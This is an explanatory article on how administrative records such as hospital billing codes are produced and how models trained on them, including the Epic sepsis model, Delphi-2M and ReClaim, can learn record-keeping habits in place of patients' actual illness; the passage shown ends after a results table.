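# What Models Learn from Administrative Records Instead of the Activity Behind Them

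## How administrative records are made

An administrative record is one that someone makes to get paid, comply with a rule or file a report. Examples include insurance claims, tax returns, company accounts and pollution reports. J-PAL's *Using administrative data for randomized evaluations*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, defines administrative data by its purpose, as data that organizations keep mainly to run their operations rather than to do research. Data left over from this work is sometimes called administrative exhaust, by analogy with engine exhaust. OLeary and Storey (2020) use the related term "exhaust data" in *Discovering and Transforming Exhaust Data to Realize Managerial Value*.

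Administrative records are attractive for machine learning because they already exist, cost little to reuse, and cover almost everybody. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the US federal budget, points out that agencies usually collect them on every person or business that a program affects, whereas a survey reaches only a sample.

People who use models trained on administrative records usually care about the underlying activity, such as a patient's illness and care or a company's business, more than the records themselves. But the model learns only from what somebody wrote on a form for a particular reason, so what it learns depends on how the records are made. A single hospital stay is enough to show most of the complications.

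### One admission, from patient to claim

*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traces the route from a hospital patient's disease to the code on the bill. It treats the disease as the true variable and the code as the observed one, and it identifies ways errors could enter at every stage. An invented patient can illustrate the route. She is 74, has pneumonia, and is covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. She has also drunk very little for several days, and her kidneys are working slightly less well than usual.

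A doctor begins with what the patient tells him. If she describes her cough but does not mention how little she has drunk, and he does not ask, that fact will be missing from every later record, even though nobody benefits from the omission.

Next, a chest X-ray shows a patch on the lung, and a blood panel shows a creatinine of 1.3 milligrams per deciliter. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a raised level suggests they are working poorly. Two days later, after fluids, the level is 1.0. Whether she had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, now depends on convention. One of the standard criteria, which BC Advantage's *Baseline Matters!* (2022) takes from the international KDIGO guidelines, is a rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours. But nobody measured her creatinine before she fell ill, so nobody saw it rise. CHS Buffalo's *Acute Kidney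 Injury* (2026), a set of slides for doctors at a hospital system in Buffalo, New York, recommends using the lowest value from the stay when the baseline is missing. By that rule she just qualifies, though she would not if her usual level was 1.1. ACDIS's *Q&A* on abnormal kidney results, from a trade association for hospital documentation specialists, covers a similar case, a creatinine of 1.9 with no baseline. That level could mean a new injury, worsening chronic disease or the effect of an infection elsewhere, and old records may be the only way to tell.

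The doctor then writes his note in the chart, the clinical record that holds a patient's notes, measurements and test results. A bag of saline has fixed the kidneys, so he may write nothing about them. Or he may write "AKI" or the full phrase, "acute kidney injury". A colleague who took over the patient would probably do the same thing in all three cases, but the billing office would not. If the doctor writes nothing, the coder cannot supply the diagnosis. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), the federal rules for US diagnosis coding, do not let coders code an abnormal laboratory result unless the provider indicates that it matters, though the coder may ask him about it if he ordered more tests or treatment. If he writes only "AKI", according to CHS Buffalo, the abbreviation leads to the code for an unspecified kidney disorder, and staff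 must send him a query. The full phrase leads straight to code N17.9, acute kidney failure. It takes the doctor longer to write but is better for the hospital, for reasons explained below.

The coder is a specialist who reads the chart after discharge and assigns diagnosis codes, which are entries from a standard list of diseases, usually the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Coders rely on the doctor's statement that a condition exists, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used, and do not judge whether it is right. Coding also removes the doctor's uncertainty from the record, in a way that depends on the setting. If a hospital inpatient's discharge summary reads "probable pneumonia", CMS and NCHS instruct the coder to record pneumonia as if the doctor had established it. If the doctor had written the same words about the same patient in an outpatient clinic, based on the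 same evidence, the coder would have had to leave pneumonia out and record something more certain, such as the cough.

Software called a grouper then sorts the stay into a payment group. CMS, the Medicare agency, defines three groups for simple pneumonia in its *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026): 193 for patients with a major complication, 194 for those with a lesser complication or coexisting disease, and 195 for those with neither. *N17.9 Acute kidney failure, unspecified*, an entry in RapidClaims' commercial code directory, lists N17.9 as a lesser complication when it is a secondary diagnosis. The kidney code therefore moves this patient from group 195 to group 194.

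Medicare multiplies a base rate by the relative weight of the patient's diagnosis group. The weight reflects the estimated cost of treating such cases and is generally higher for groups with complications. WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary, puts the base operating rate for fiscal 2026 at $6,752.61, so each additional 0.1 in weight adds about $675 before adjustments. A few words documenting a complication in the chart can bring the hospital that extra payment.

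The insurer receives a claim, which is a bill listing the coded diagnoses and procedures. It does not show the two creatinine values, the lack of a baseline or the word "probable". The insurer may also dispute the codes. BC Advantage describes a payer that downgraded a claim because an acute kidney injury, which the coder had properly taken from the chart, did not meet clinical criteria. CHS Buffalo advises its doctors on how to find supporting documentation and appeal such denials. Hospitals earn more if the diagnosis is accepted and insurers pay less if it is rejected, so the kidney code in a research dataset may partly reflect how the two settled a billing dispute.

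### A simple model of the record

Let R be the record, X the underlying activity, P the recording process (the decisions, rules and forms that determine what people write down) and I the incentive. Then

R = f(X, P, I)

which states only that the record depends on all three. Strictly speaking, the incentive is part of the recording process. It gets its own letter because a payer can change it with one new rule while the forms, the staff and the patients stay as they were. In the example, X is the pneumonia and the strained kidneys, P includes the rule about abbreviations and the convention for a missing baseline, and I is the difference in payment between groups 195 and 194.

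Suppose a developer trains a model to predict R. Its users may want to know who has kidney injury, but the training data show only who has the code. The code is then a proxy target, a recorded quantity that the model learns to predict in place of the one its users care about. Because the model is trained to predict the code, it learns whatever mixture of X, P and I predicts the code best.

If two hospitals have identical patients but only one pays staff to ask doctors about every raised creatinine result, that hospital's claims will list more kidney injury. A model that uses the hospital's name as an input will predict more kidney injury there, and its developers will find that it correctly predicts new claims from the same hospitals. Its predictions will become wrong if the second hospital hires similar staff or Medicare stops paying extra for the kidney injury code, even if the patients'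 health stays the same.

### Four ways a record departs from the activity

The simplest way a record can differ from the activity behind it is omission, when something happened and nobody wrote it down. Omissions are not always harmless or random. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) describes patients who arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department. The staff had spent little time documenting symptoms, so in the data these patients looked healthy apart from having died.

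With selective measurement, the entry is accurate but exists only because somebody was worried enough to look. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* describes health records as representing clinicians' observations of a patient and actions on the patient, not the patient. Clinicians measure creatinine at irregular intervals, and more often when people are ill. The decision to test can be as informative as the result, since a doctor who orders blood work in the middle of the night usually has a reason for concern. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that, on average, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time.

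Records omit some information because the form has no place for it. The staff in the example knew that the creatinine had reached 1.3 and then fallen, but N17.9 has no field for either number. A diagnosis code also doesn't normally show when the doctor reached the diagnosis. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* identifies this gap as a serious obstacle to predicting events during a stay. Hospital charge lists have a similar limit. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues print a sample from a heart attack patient's first day that includes two tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, along with a chest X-ray and an aspirin tablet. The sample gives the quantity of each item but no results.

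Finally, incentives change what people record. The extreme case is upcoding, which means recording more or worse disease than the case warrants in order to raise payment. More commonly, a hospital has more reason to ask its doctors about a missing diagnosis if adding it would move the patient into a better-paid group. If our patient really did have a kidney injury, the query that put it on the claim made the record more accurate, even though the hospital sent it for the money. An incentive can therefore fill gaps in one part of a record and leave gaps elsewhere, which makes its effect hard to guess from the claims alone.

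### Measuring the distance

Researchers usually measure how far codes differ from the activity by comparing them with a chart review, in which trained readers use fixed criteria to establish what each patient had. For example, reviewers might check the charts of 1,000 hypothetical pneumonia admissions for acute kidney injury.

| | Kidney injury on chart review | No kidney injury on chart review | Total |
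|---|---|---|---|
| Code on the claim | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| No code on the claim | 100 | 780 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the record marks as cases, which in this table is 100 of 200, or 50%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recorded cases that are true cases, which is 100 of 120, or 83%. The two can differ widely. Here, a patient with the code very probably has the disease, but the codes miss half of those who have it. A researcher could therefore use the codes to select a group of patients who mostly have kidney disease, but not to count everyone who has it.

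Both measures treat the record as a yes or no. Most models instead give each patient a score, and the common measure for scores is AUC. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

An AUC depends on what the tester used as the truth. A model that reproduced the codes in the table perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.74 against the chart review, but developers who had only claims would test it against the codes and get an AUC of 1.

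Chart review brings a researcher closer to the patient's actual condition, but it has limits too. Reviewers cannot find what the doctor never wrote, and the diagnosis in the chart is itself a judgment. O'Malley and colleagues argue that diagnostic labels have no true gold standard. Their example is the transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. No blood test or scan could confirm it when they wrote, and clinicians who assessed the same patients agreed on the diagnosis only 57% of the time.

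### What more data can and cannot do

A larger dataset sharpens the estimate of R. Take the table again, but without the chart review, so that all anyone can see is that 12% of admissions carry the kidney code. With 1,000 admissions, the margin of error on that figure is about 2 percentage points either way. With a million it is about 0.06. The recorded rate r follows from three quantities that nobody can see in the claims:

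r = x·s + (1 − x)·e

Here x is the true share of patients with kidney injury, s is the sensitivity of the code, and e is the share of patients without the injury who get the code. The recording process and the incentive affect the recorded rate through s and e. In the table, x is 20%, s is 50% and e is 2.5%, which gives a recorded rate of 12%. A true rate of 12% with perfect coding would give the same result, as would a true rate of 30% with coders who record 40% of true cases and no false ones. The claims fit all three possibilities equally well, so no number of claims could determine x. Statisticians say that x is not identifiable from these data. Estimating it requires other information, such as a sample of reviewed charts, a change in the payment rules or a defensible assumption about s and e.

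Giving the model more inputs, such as age, drugs and test orders, does not by itself remove the difficulty. The model then estimates r separately for each type of patient, and each estimate mixes x, s and e in the same way.

Hripcsak and colleagues tried to reproduce a 1997 study by Fine and colleagues, who had used carefully curated data to sort pneumonia patients into five classes of severity and report the death rate in each. They drew 18,715 cases with corroborating evidence of pneumonia from a New York hospital's database, which combined billing codes, laboratory results, X-ray reports and notes. The death rates roughly followed those in the 1997 study, but in all five classes the confidence interval did not include the earlier value. Patients classed as healthiest died at almost twice the rate of those in the next class, partly because they included people who had died in the emergency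 room with very little documentation.

The researchers then required each case to have a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. That left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the original number, and the death rates no longer differed statistically from the reference. Some of that agreement reflects the wider margins of error in a smaller sample. The discharge-summary rule also improved the match by excluding people who died soon after arrival, and Hripcsak and colleagues suspect that it removed some of the sickest patients along with the misfiled ones. Still, the death rate for the healthiest class was much closer to the reference than it had been in the sample nearly ten times as large. The diagnosis code was a billing code, so the administrative part of the record evidently contained information that the notes and X-ray reports did not. A manual review of cases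 had revealed what was wrong with the larger sample, but the team concedes that without Fine's results, it would have been hard to tell whether the smaller one could be trusted.

### The same structure outside medicine

R = f(X, P, I) also applies outside hospitals. For a company's accounts, X is the business itself, including the goods it ships and whether customers pay. P is the accounting standards, the firm's own procedures and the audit. I includes profit-based bonuses, which push reported profit up, and taxes, which push it down. If a firm ships goods in December and is paid in February, it has to decide which year the sale belongs to. Accountants handle this with accruals, entries that record income or costs in a different period from the cash payment. The form limits what is recorded here too, since staff know-how mostly has no line on the balance sheet. Regulatory filings work in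 the same way. Open Risk Manual's *Administrative Data* lists corporate tax returns, utility regulation and building permits as typical sources, and the White House volume adds the pollution data that US agencies collect to administer the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. For a factory's emissions report, X is what leaves the chimney, P determines which chimneys have a monitor and how often someone reads it, and I is the fine for exceeding the limit. If operators know when readings will be taken, they have a reason to run cleaner on those days, so the report can understate the factory's usual emissions even when every reading is correct.

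People who build and study models trained on administrative records disagree about how much the way those records are made matters. Some think a model mostly learns the record-keeping, so its accuracy on records is weak evidence that it has learned anything about the activity. Others think the records, despite their faults, follow the activity closely enough that a model with enough data will learn the activity too. A third group thinks the record-keeping is itself worth learning, because it contains the judgments of the clinicians, accountants and officials who produced it.

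## The view that models learn the record-keeping

On this view, a model trained on records can predict well by picking up what professionals already suspected and did. Doctors order tests, start drugs and call in specialists because something worries them, so their decisions are a good guide to what will happen to the patient. A model can use those decisions to produce an accurate risk score while adding little to what the doctors already knew. It would be of little use to a doctor who wants a warning about a patient nobody is worried about yet.

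Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues set out the argument in 2021. They describe a cycle in which a patient's condition shapes what the clinician believes, the belief shapes what the clinician does, and treatment changes the patient's condition. They call an entry in the record clinician-initiated if it exists because a clinician made a decision about that patient. Examples are prescriptions, referrals, diagnoses and orders for non-routine tests. The category excludes routine orders and direct measurements of the body. When a clinician orders a troponin test for a patient with chest pain, the order is clinician-initiated, but the troponin level is a direct measurement.

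Whether a model learns the record-keeping or the activity behind it matters when the two disagree. Suppose a doctor orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition, then rules it out when the result is normal. A model that relies on the order will keep reporting a high risk until her next decisions reach the record. She may order more tests just to explain the high score.

Developers sometimes acknowledge that their own models learn the record-keeping. *EHR2Path* (2025) presents a model that forecasts the next entries in a hospital patient's record. It warns that the model's signal mixes changes in the patient with how the hospital measures and documents them. It also warns that a sparse forecast shows what staff will probably record next and may leave out much that is true of the patient.

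### Predicting outcomes from the first day's charges

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from clinicians' decisions and almost nothing else. They used a billing database covering 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They trained the model to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of about a week or more. It received the patient's demographics, some details of the admission (such as whether it was an emergency) and a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first calendar day, but no test results, vital signs or notes.

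They compared its AUCs with those Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018 for models using full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full-record benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these results close, and conclude that full-record models may get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders". The results look less close when the AUCs are read as rates of ranking errors. The charges model ranks a patient who died below one who survived about 11% of the time, while the benchmark makes fewer than half as many of these errors, at about 5%. The relative gap is narrower for readmission, at 29% for the charges model and 23% for the benchmark.

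The comparison is also indirect, because nobody ran the two models on the same patients. The benchmark covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals and was tuned to each, whereas one charges model covered all 973 hospitals. The benchmark used a full 24 hours of data, but the charges model used only the first calendar day, which was half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. Rajkomar and colleagues also used more than 200,000 processor-hours to search for a good design, while the charges models trained in less than a day. These differences mostly put the charges model at a disadvantage, so the gap might have been smaller without them. But the two groups of patients also differed, which could have moved the AUCs in either direction.

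Even a perfect tie would show only that clinicians' decisions are enough to predict these outcomes, not that the full-record models relied on them. A patient whose heart is failing has both abnormal test results and a worried doctor, so two models could rank patients the same way using different evidence. Demographics and admission details, without any charges, also captured most of the signal in all three tasks. Some of these, such as the admitting doctor's specialty, reflect a clinician's judgment, but others, such as the patient's age, do not.

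Another result fits the view better. The team trained a second model only on heart attack patients, and it predicted outcomes for later heart attack patients better than the general model did, although the general model had learned from far more admissions. They explain this by arguing that an order means different things in different settings. Once doctors have diagnosed a heart attack, they follow a standard course of care, so a departure from it suggests something unusual. A model trained on all patients has to infer doctors' reasoning across hundreds of conditions. The result supports this explanation but does not prove it, because a specialized model might also predict better for simpler reasons, such as the same risk factor mattering more in one disease than in another.

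### The Epic sepsis model

The next test used a sepsis model that hospitals already relied on. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its early symptoms are vague, and Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it can be hard to tell who can go home with antibiotics and who may need intensive care. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sold the model, which gave every inpatient a new sepsis score every 20 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

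Testers normally count only the scores from before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often start treatment earlier. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis in a patient whose doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked how much this mattered using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center from 2018 to 2020. Of these, 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers treated the first of these orders as a sign that clinicians had recognized the problem, and scored the model with three cut-offs.

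| Scores counted | AUC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The PPV was 5%, so patients flagged at that stage were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients overall.

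Part of the fall has a less damning explanation, which is that the record contains less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the simple one 0.09, which suggests that more than half of Epic's loss came from having earlier and sparser data. The rest of the loss is better evidence that Epic's model depended on clinicians' orders. Results for different cut-offs also suggest this dependence. The AUC was 0.61 for scores from before staff ordered fluids, but only 0.53 for scores from before they ordered a blood culture, which doctors tend to do when they strongly suspect sepsis.

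Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she and her colleagues suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". In the same article, an Epic spokesperson replied that hospitals using the model in their own workflows had published good results, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, without more antibiotic use overall.

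The mortality figure has its own weakness, which is important because the source of the model's accuracy may not matter much if the model saves lives. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trace the figure, a 44% reduction, to a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, who used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. The alert was introduced during an effort to improve sepsis care, when staff were watching more closely for the condition and may have detected milder cases. Adding milder cases lowers the death rate among patients with a sepsis code even if no patient's chance of survival improves.

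### The successor and other sepsis models

Epic also replied that the Michigan team had tested an old product. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, a spokesperson says that hospitals using an updated version had seen timelier alerts and fewer false positives. Version 2, which came out in 2022, uses a different method, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who evaluated version 1 in 2021 complained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Version 2 instead learned to predict Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines failing organs with a suspected infection.

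The new version does much better on the Michigan test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. At the University of Michigan, where version 1 had fallen to 0.47, version 2 fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Its correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

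Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. They ran the model silently, so its alerts could not have changed what doctors did. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75, but a second measure, which is higher when fewer of the flagged patients are false alarms, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This makes the drop in AUC hard to interpret.

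These results are strong evidence that a sepsis model can do more than repeat what doctors already suspect. They are weaker evidence that it detects sepsis independently of doctors, because in practice hospitals using Sepsis-3 identify a suspected infection by checking whether staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed does not count as a case, and if a model flagged her, that would be counted as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out everyone who never received treatment. Version 2 can evidently predict which patients will deteriorate and get treated, but neither study could test whether it finds the patients whom doctors miss altogether.

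The high AUCs are also partly due to how researchers calculate them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, also in Massachusetts. They first gave each hospitalization a single score, as most such studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but the method ignores false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger false alarms, because their median stay was only 4.7 hours. When the team checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of the model's scores, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts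 had not retrained the model on local patients, which may explain why the other two studies found a smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues, for example, report an AUC of 0.84 for individual scores over the same eight-hour window.

Dutta and colleagues cite still higher figures for other sepsis models, with an AUC of 0.95 for SepsisFinder (Karolinska Institute, Sweden) and 0.90 for DeepAISE (Emory University), but they note that both come from past records, not live use. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

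### Delphi-2M and the source of a diagnosis

The hospital studies infer what a model has learned from changes in its accuracy, while more recent work has looked for traces of the recording process in the predictions themselves. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M, which treats diagnosis codes much as a language model treats words. From the codes in a person's history and the age at which each first appears, it predicts which code will come next and when. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of about half a million British volunteers. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and its average AUC on participants held back from training was about 0.76.

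UK Biobank assembles its diagnoses from several sources, including participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries. Some participants lack data from one or more of these sources, and those without hospital records are missing all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. Delphi-2M learned this pattern without receiving labels for the source of each code. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people whose history already included another hospital record. For septicemia, a severe infection of the blood that hospitals record in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

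Suppose two people are equally likely to get septicemia, but UK Biobank has hospital records for only one of them. If the other spent a week in hospital with septicemia, the dataset would not show it. A model scores better on such data if it predicts very little septicemia for people whose histories contain only the sort of diagnosis a family doctor makes. Those predictions would fit the dataset but underestimate the second person's risk.

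Part of the tenfold difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker than people who have not. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations reflect how patients move through the health system, but conclude that others are artifacts of incomplete data and that the model exploited gaps specific to UK Biobank. They do not estimate how much of the tenfold difference comes from each cause.

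Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, trained a similar model of about the same size, inspired by Delphi-2M, on 5.1 million diagnoses from UK Biobank. They then used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal states into thousands of simpler components, or features. One feature responded to events dated 1 July, apparently a placeholder date for illnesses that participants reported themselves. Self-reports accounted for 98.6% of the feature's activity. When the researchers moved those events to 15 June, the feature switched off, and when they moved other events to 1 July, it switched on in 91% of cases.

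One of the model's internal features therefore represented a clerical convention. The team did not test whether that feature alters the model's disease predictions, and the largest group of features marked particular diagnoses. But in a separate exercise, they used the features to classify patients with treatment-resistant depression. The ten inputs they chose to interpret included anxiety, back pain and obesity, as well as one that mostly tracked whether a diagnosis came from primary care.

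### Testing Delphi-2M in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M, without retraining, to 1.93 million people in Danish national registries, which have different gaps from UK Biobank. Its average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 on later records from UK Biobank. The Danish registries lack data on weight, smoking and drinking, and their absence might account for part of the small drop. The diseases the model predicted well in Britain were mostly the ones it predicted well in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. If Delphi-2M had mainly learned the gaps in UK Biobank, it should have failed on the Danish data.

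This is a strong reply to the narrow form of the objection. Delphi-2M may have learned some quirks of one British dataset, but most of its ability to rank people by risk did not depend on them.

The Danish test reveals less about recording habits that the two countries share. The Danish diagnoses are also administrative records, taken from registers of hospital admissions and causes of death. The researchers converted them to the same ICD codes and removed any code that UK Biobank did not use. In both countries, a disease enters the record only after somebody looks for it, and frequent visits give doctors more chances to look. Knowledge of who gets diagnosed would transfer to Denmark as easily as knowledge of who gets ill, and both would improve a model's results, because the test checked predictions against Danish codes. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of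 Clinical Data*, argue more generally that agreement between sites can refute a claim about biology but cannot establish one.

AUC also limits the test because it measures only how well the model ranks people by risk. It would be the same if Delphi-2M's estimate of septicemia risk were three times too high for every Dane.

### Training on diagnoses and training on blood tests

To distinguish illness from its record, researchers need measurements that don't depend on a doctor's decision to test. UK Biobank has them because it took blood from its volunteers when they enrolled, whatever their health. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used the results for 186,449 participants whose medical records they could also follow. Among people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment for it on record. The figure was 32% for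 chronic kidney disease and 62% for anemia, a shortage of hemoglobin in the blood.

The researchers then trained models on the same inputs, taken from each person's earlier records, to predict either the recorded diagnosis or the blood result. Each model selected the 10% of undiagnosed people it rated most likely to have the condition. Compared with the models trained on blood results, those trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range values, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anemia.

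Some of that gap arose because the two kinds of model learned from different groups of people. The blood-trained models used only participants without a diagnosis. In a stricter comparison, the team kept the group the same and added the undiagnosed cases to the recorded ones. Models trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on both.

The diabetes result needs some care because the whole difference came from non-white participants. Among those without a diagnosis, the blood-trained model selected 74% for testing, and the other model selected 26%. Only about 3% of the people the blood-trained model selected had diabetes-range values. Jeong and colleagues add that the test they used can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar.

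Anemia gives the clearest evidence. Of the models trained on four different targets, the one that best predicted who would later be diagnosed with anemia was the worst at identifying who had low hemoglobin at enrollment. A developer with only the records would have tested all four against later diagnoses and chosen that model.

The model trained on diagnoses fell further behind the one trained on blood tests when researchers counted only more serious cases of anemia. For hemoglobin below 11 grams per deciliter, a stricter threshold than the standard 12 for women and 13 for men, it found 48% fewer cases. Doctors may often be right not to diagnose borderline results, but if that were the main reason for the gap, it should have shrunk.

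The model trained on diagnoses was still much better than random testing. At the standard thresholds, a clinic would need 33 tests to find one case of anemia if it tested undiagnosed people at random, 15 if it used the model trained on diagnoses, and 11 if it used the model trained on blood results.

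## The view that the records are good enough at scale

Some researchers think practical gains, such as the saving in blood tests for anemia, are what matter. They accept that codes are flawed but argue that a large enough collection of them tracks illness closely enough to be useful.

Part of their case is that claims cover more of a patient's care than a hospital's own records do. An insurer receives a bill from every provider that seeks payment from it, so claims include her care from the family doctor, the hospital and the pharmacy. A hospital's records leave out care she receives elsewhere, so a blank year could mean that she was well or that another hospital treated her. Insurers also know when they covered her, so a covered year without claims means that nobody billed them for any care. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and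 colleagues (2026) make this argument for training models on claims. Such data would avoid much of the trouble that Delphi-2M had with UK Biobank, where some participants had no hospital records. Claims still leave out the uninsured, and patients can disappear from the data when they change insurers.

Errors in the codes also do less damage to some uses than to others. Rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded rate gives

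r = e + (s − e)·x

where x is now one patient's true risk, s is the sensitivity of the code, and e is the chance that someone without the disease gets the code anyway. If s and e are the same for everyone, and s is larger than e, then a patient with a higher true risk always has a higher recorded risk. With the earlier values of 50% for s and 2.5% for e, a patient whose true risk is 10% has a recorded risk of 7.25%, and one whose true risk is 40% has a recorded risk of 21.5%. Both recorded figures are wrong, but their order is right. A model with enough data could therefore rank patients correctly by illness after learning only from codes, and a clinic deciding whom to test first needs only the ranking.

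This stops working if the errors differ between patients. Suppose the patient with the 40% risk rarely sees a doctor, so s is only 10% for her. Her recorded risk drops to 5.5%, and the model ranks her below the healthier patient no matter how much data it has.

Nobody can tell from claims data alone how evenly the errors are distributed, so the evidence for this view is indirect. Researchers check whether a model trained on claims still works on data from elsewhere, and whether conclusions drawn from claims match those from better sources.

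### How ReClaim works

Ma and colleagues trained ReClaim, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models), on claims from MarketScan, a commercial collection of US insurance data. The data included 43.8 billion medical events from more than 200 million people in employer, Medicare and Medicaid plans. They removed people with too little data, such as those with under 180 days of enrollment, and set aside two groups of a million people each for testing. That left 118 million people for training, and the average record covered 45 months.

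The team first turned each person's claims into a sequence of tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. They give the invented example of a man born in 1974. His tokens for November 2020 include an outpatient visit, codes for chest pain and type 2 diabetes, an electrocardiogram, several blood tests and a cost of about $300, followed by a pharmacy claim for the diabetes drug metformin at about $50. The sequence lists the blood tests but not their results.

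Ma and colleagues dated events only by month. They had also tried days and weeks on a small version of the model, but months gave the best predictions, with a mean AUC of 0.616 against 0.597 for days. They suggest that reporting delays scramble the order of events within a month, which would make the exact dates mostly noise.

In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in each sequence, which could be a disease, a drug, a price or the number of months until the next visit. For post-training, the team took 100,000 of the same records, inserted a marker at a random point in each one, and kept only the diagnoses after it that were new to the patient. This taught the model to list only future diseases after the marker. To estimate someone's risk of a disease, the researchers feed in that person's history, add the marker and read the score the model gives to the code for that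 disease.

### How well its predictions carry over

For each of 1,208 diseases, the team tested whether ReClaim could tell people who later received the disease's code from people of the same sex and similar age who never did. The history it used ended at least a year before the code appeared. They compared it with Delphi, the design behind Delphi-2M, and with LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. They trained both on the same claims, with a separate LightGBM model for each disease. They repeated the test on claims from 2023 onward and on the records of two hospital systems. The number of diseases they could test varied from 1,024 to 1,208.

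| Mean AUC | ReClaim | Delphi | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims up to 2022 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.663 |
| Claims from 2023 | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.504 |
| Stanford hospital records | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.647 |
| Yale New Haven hospital records | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

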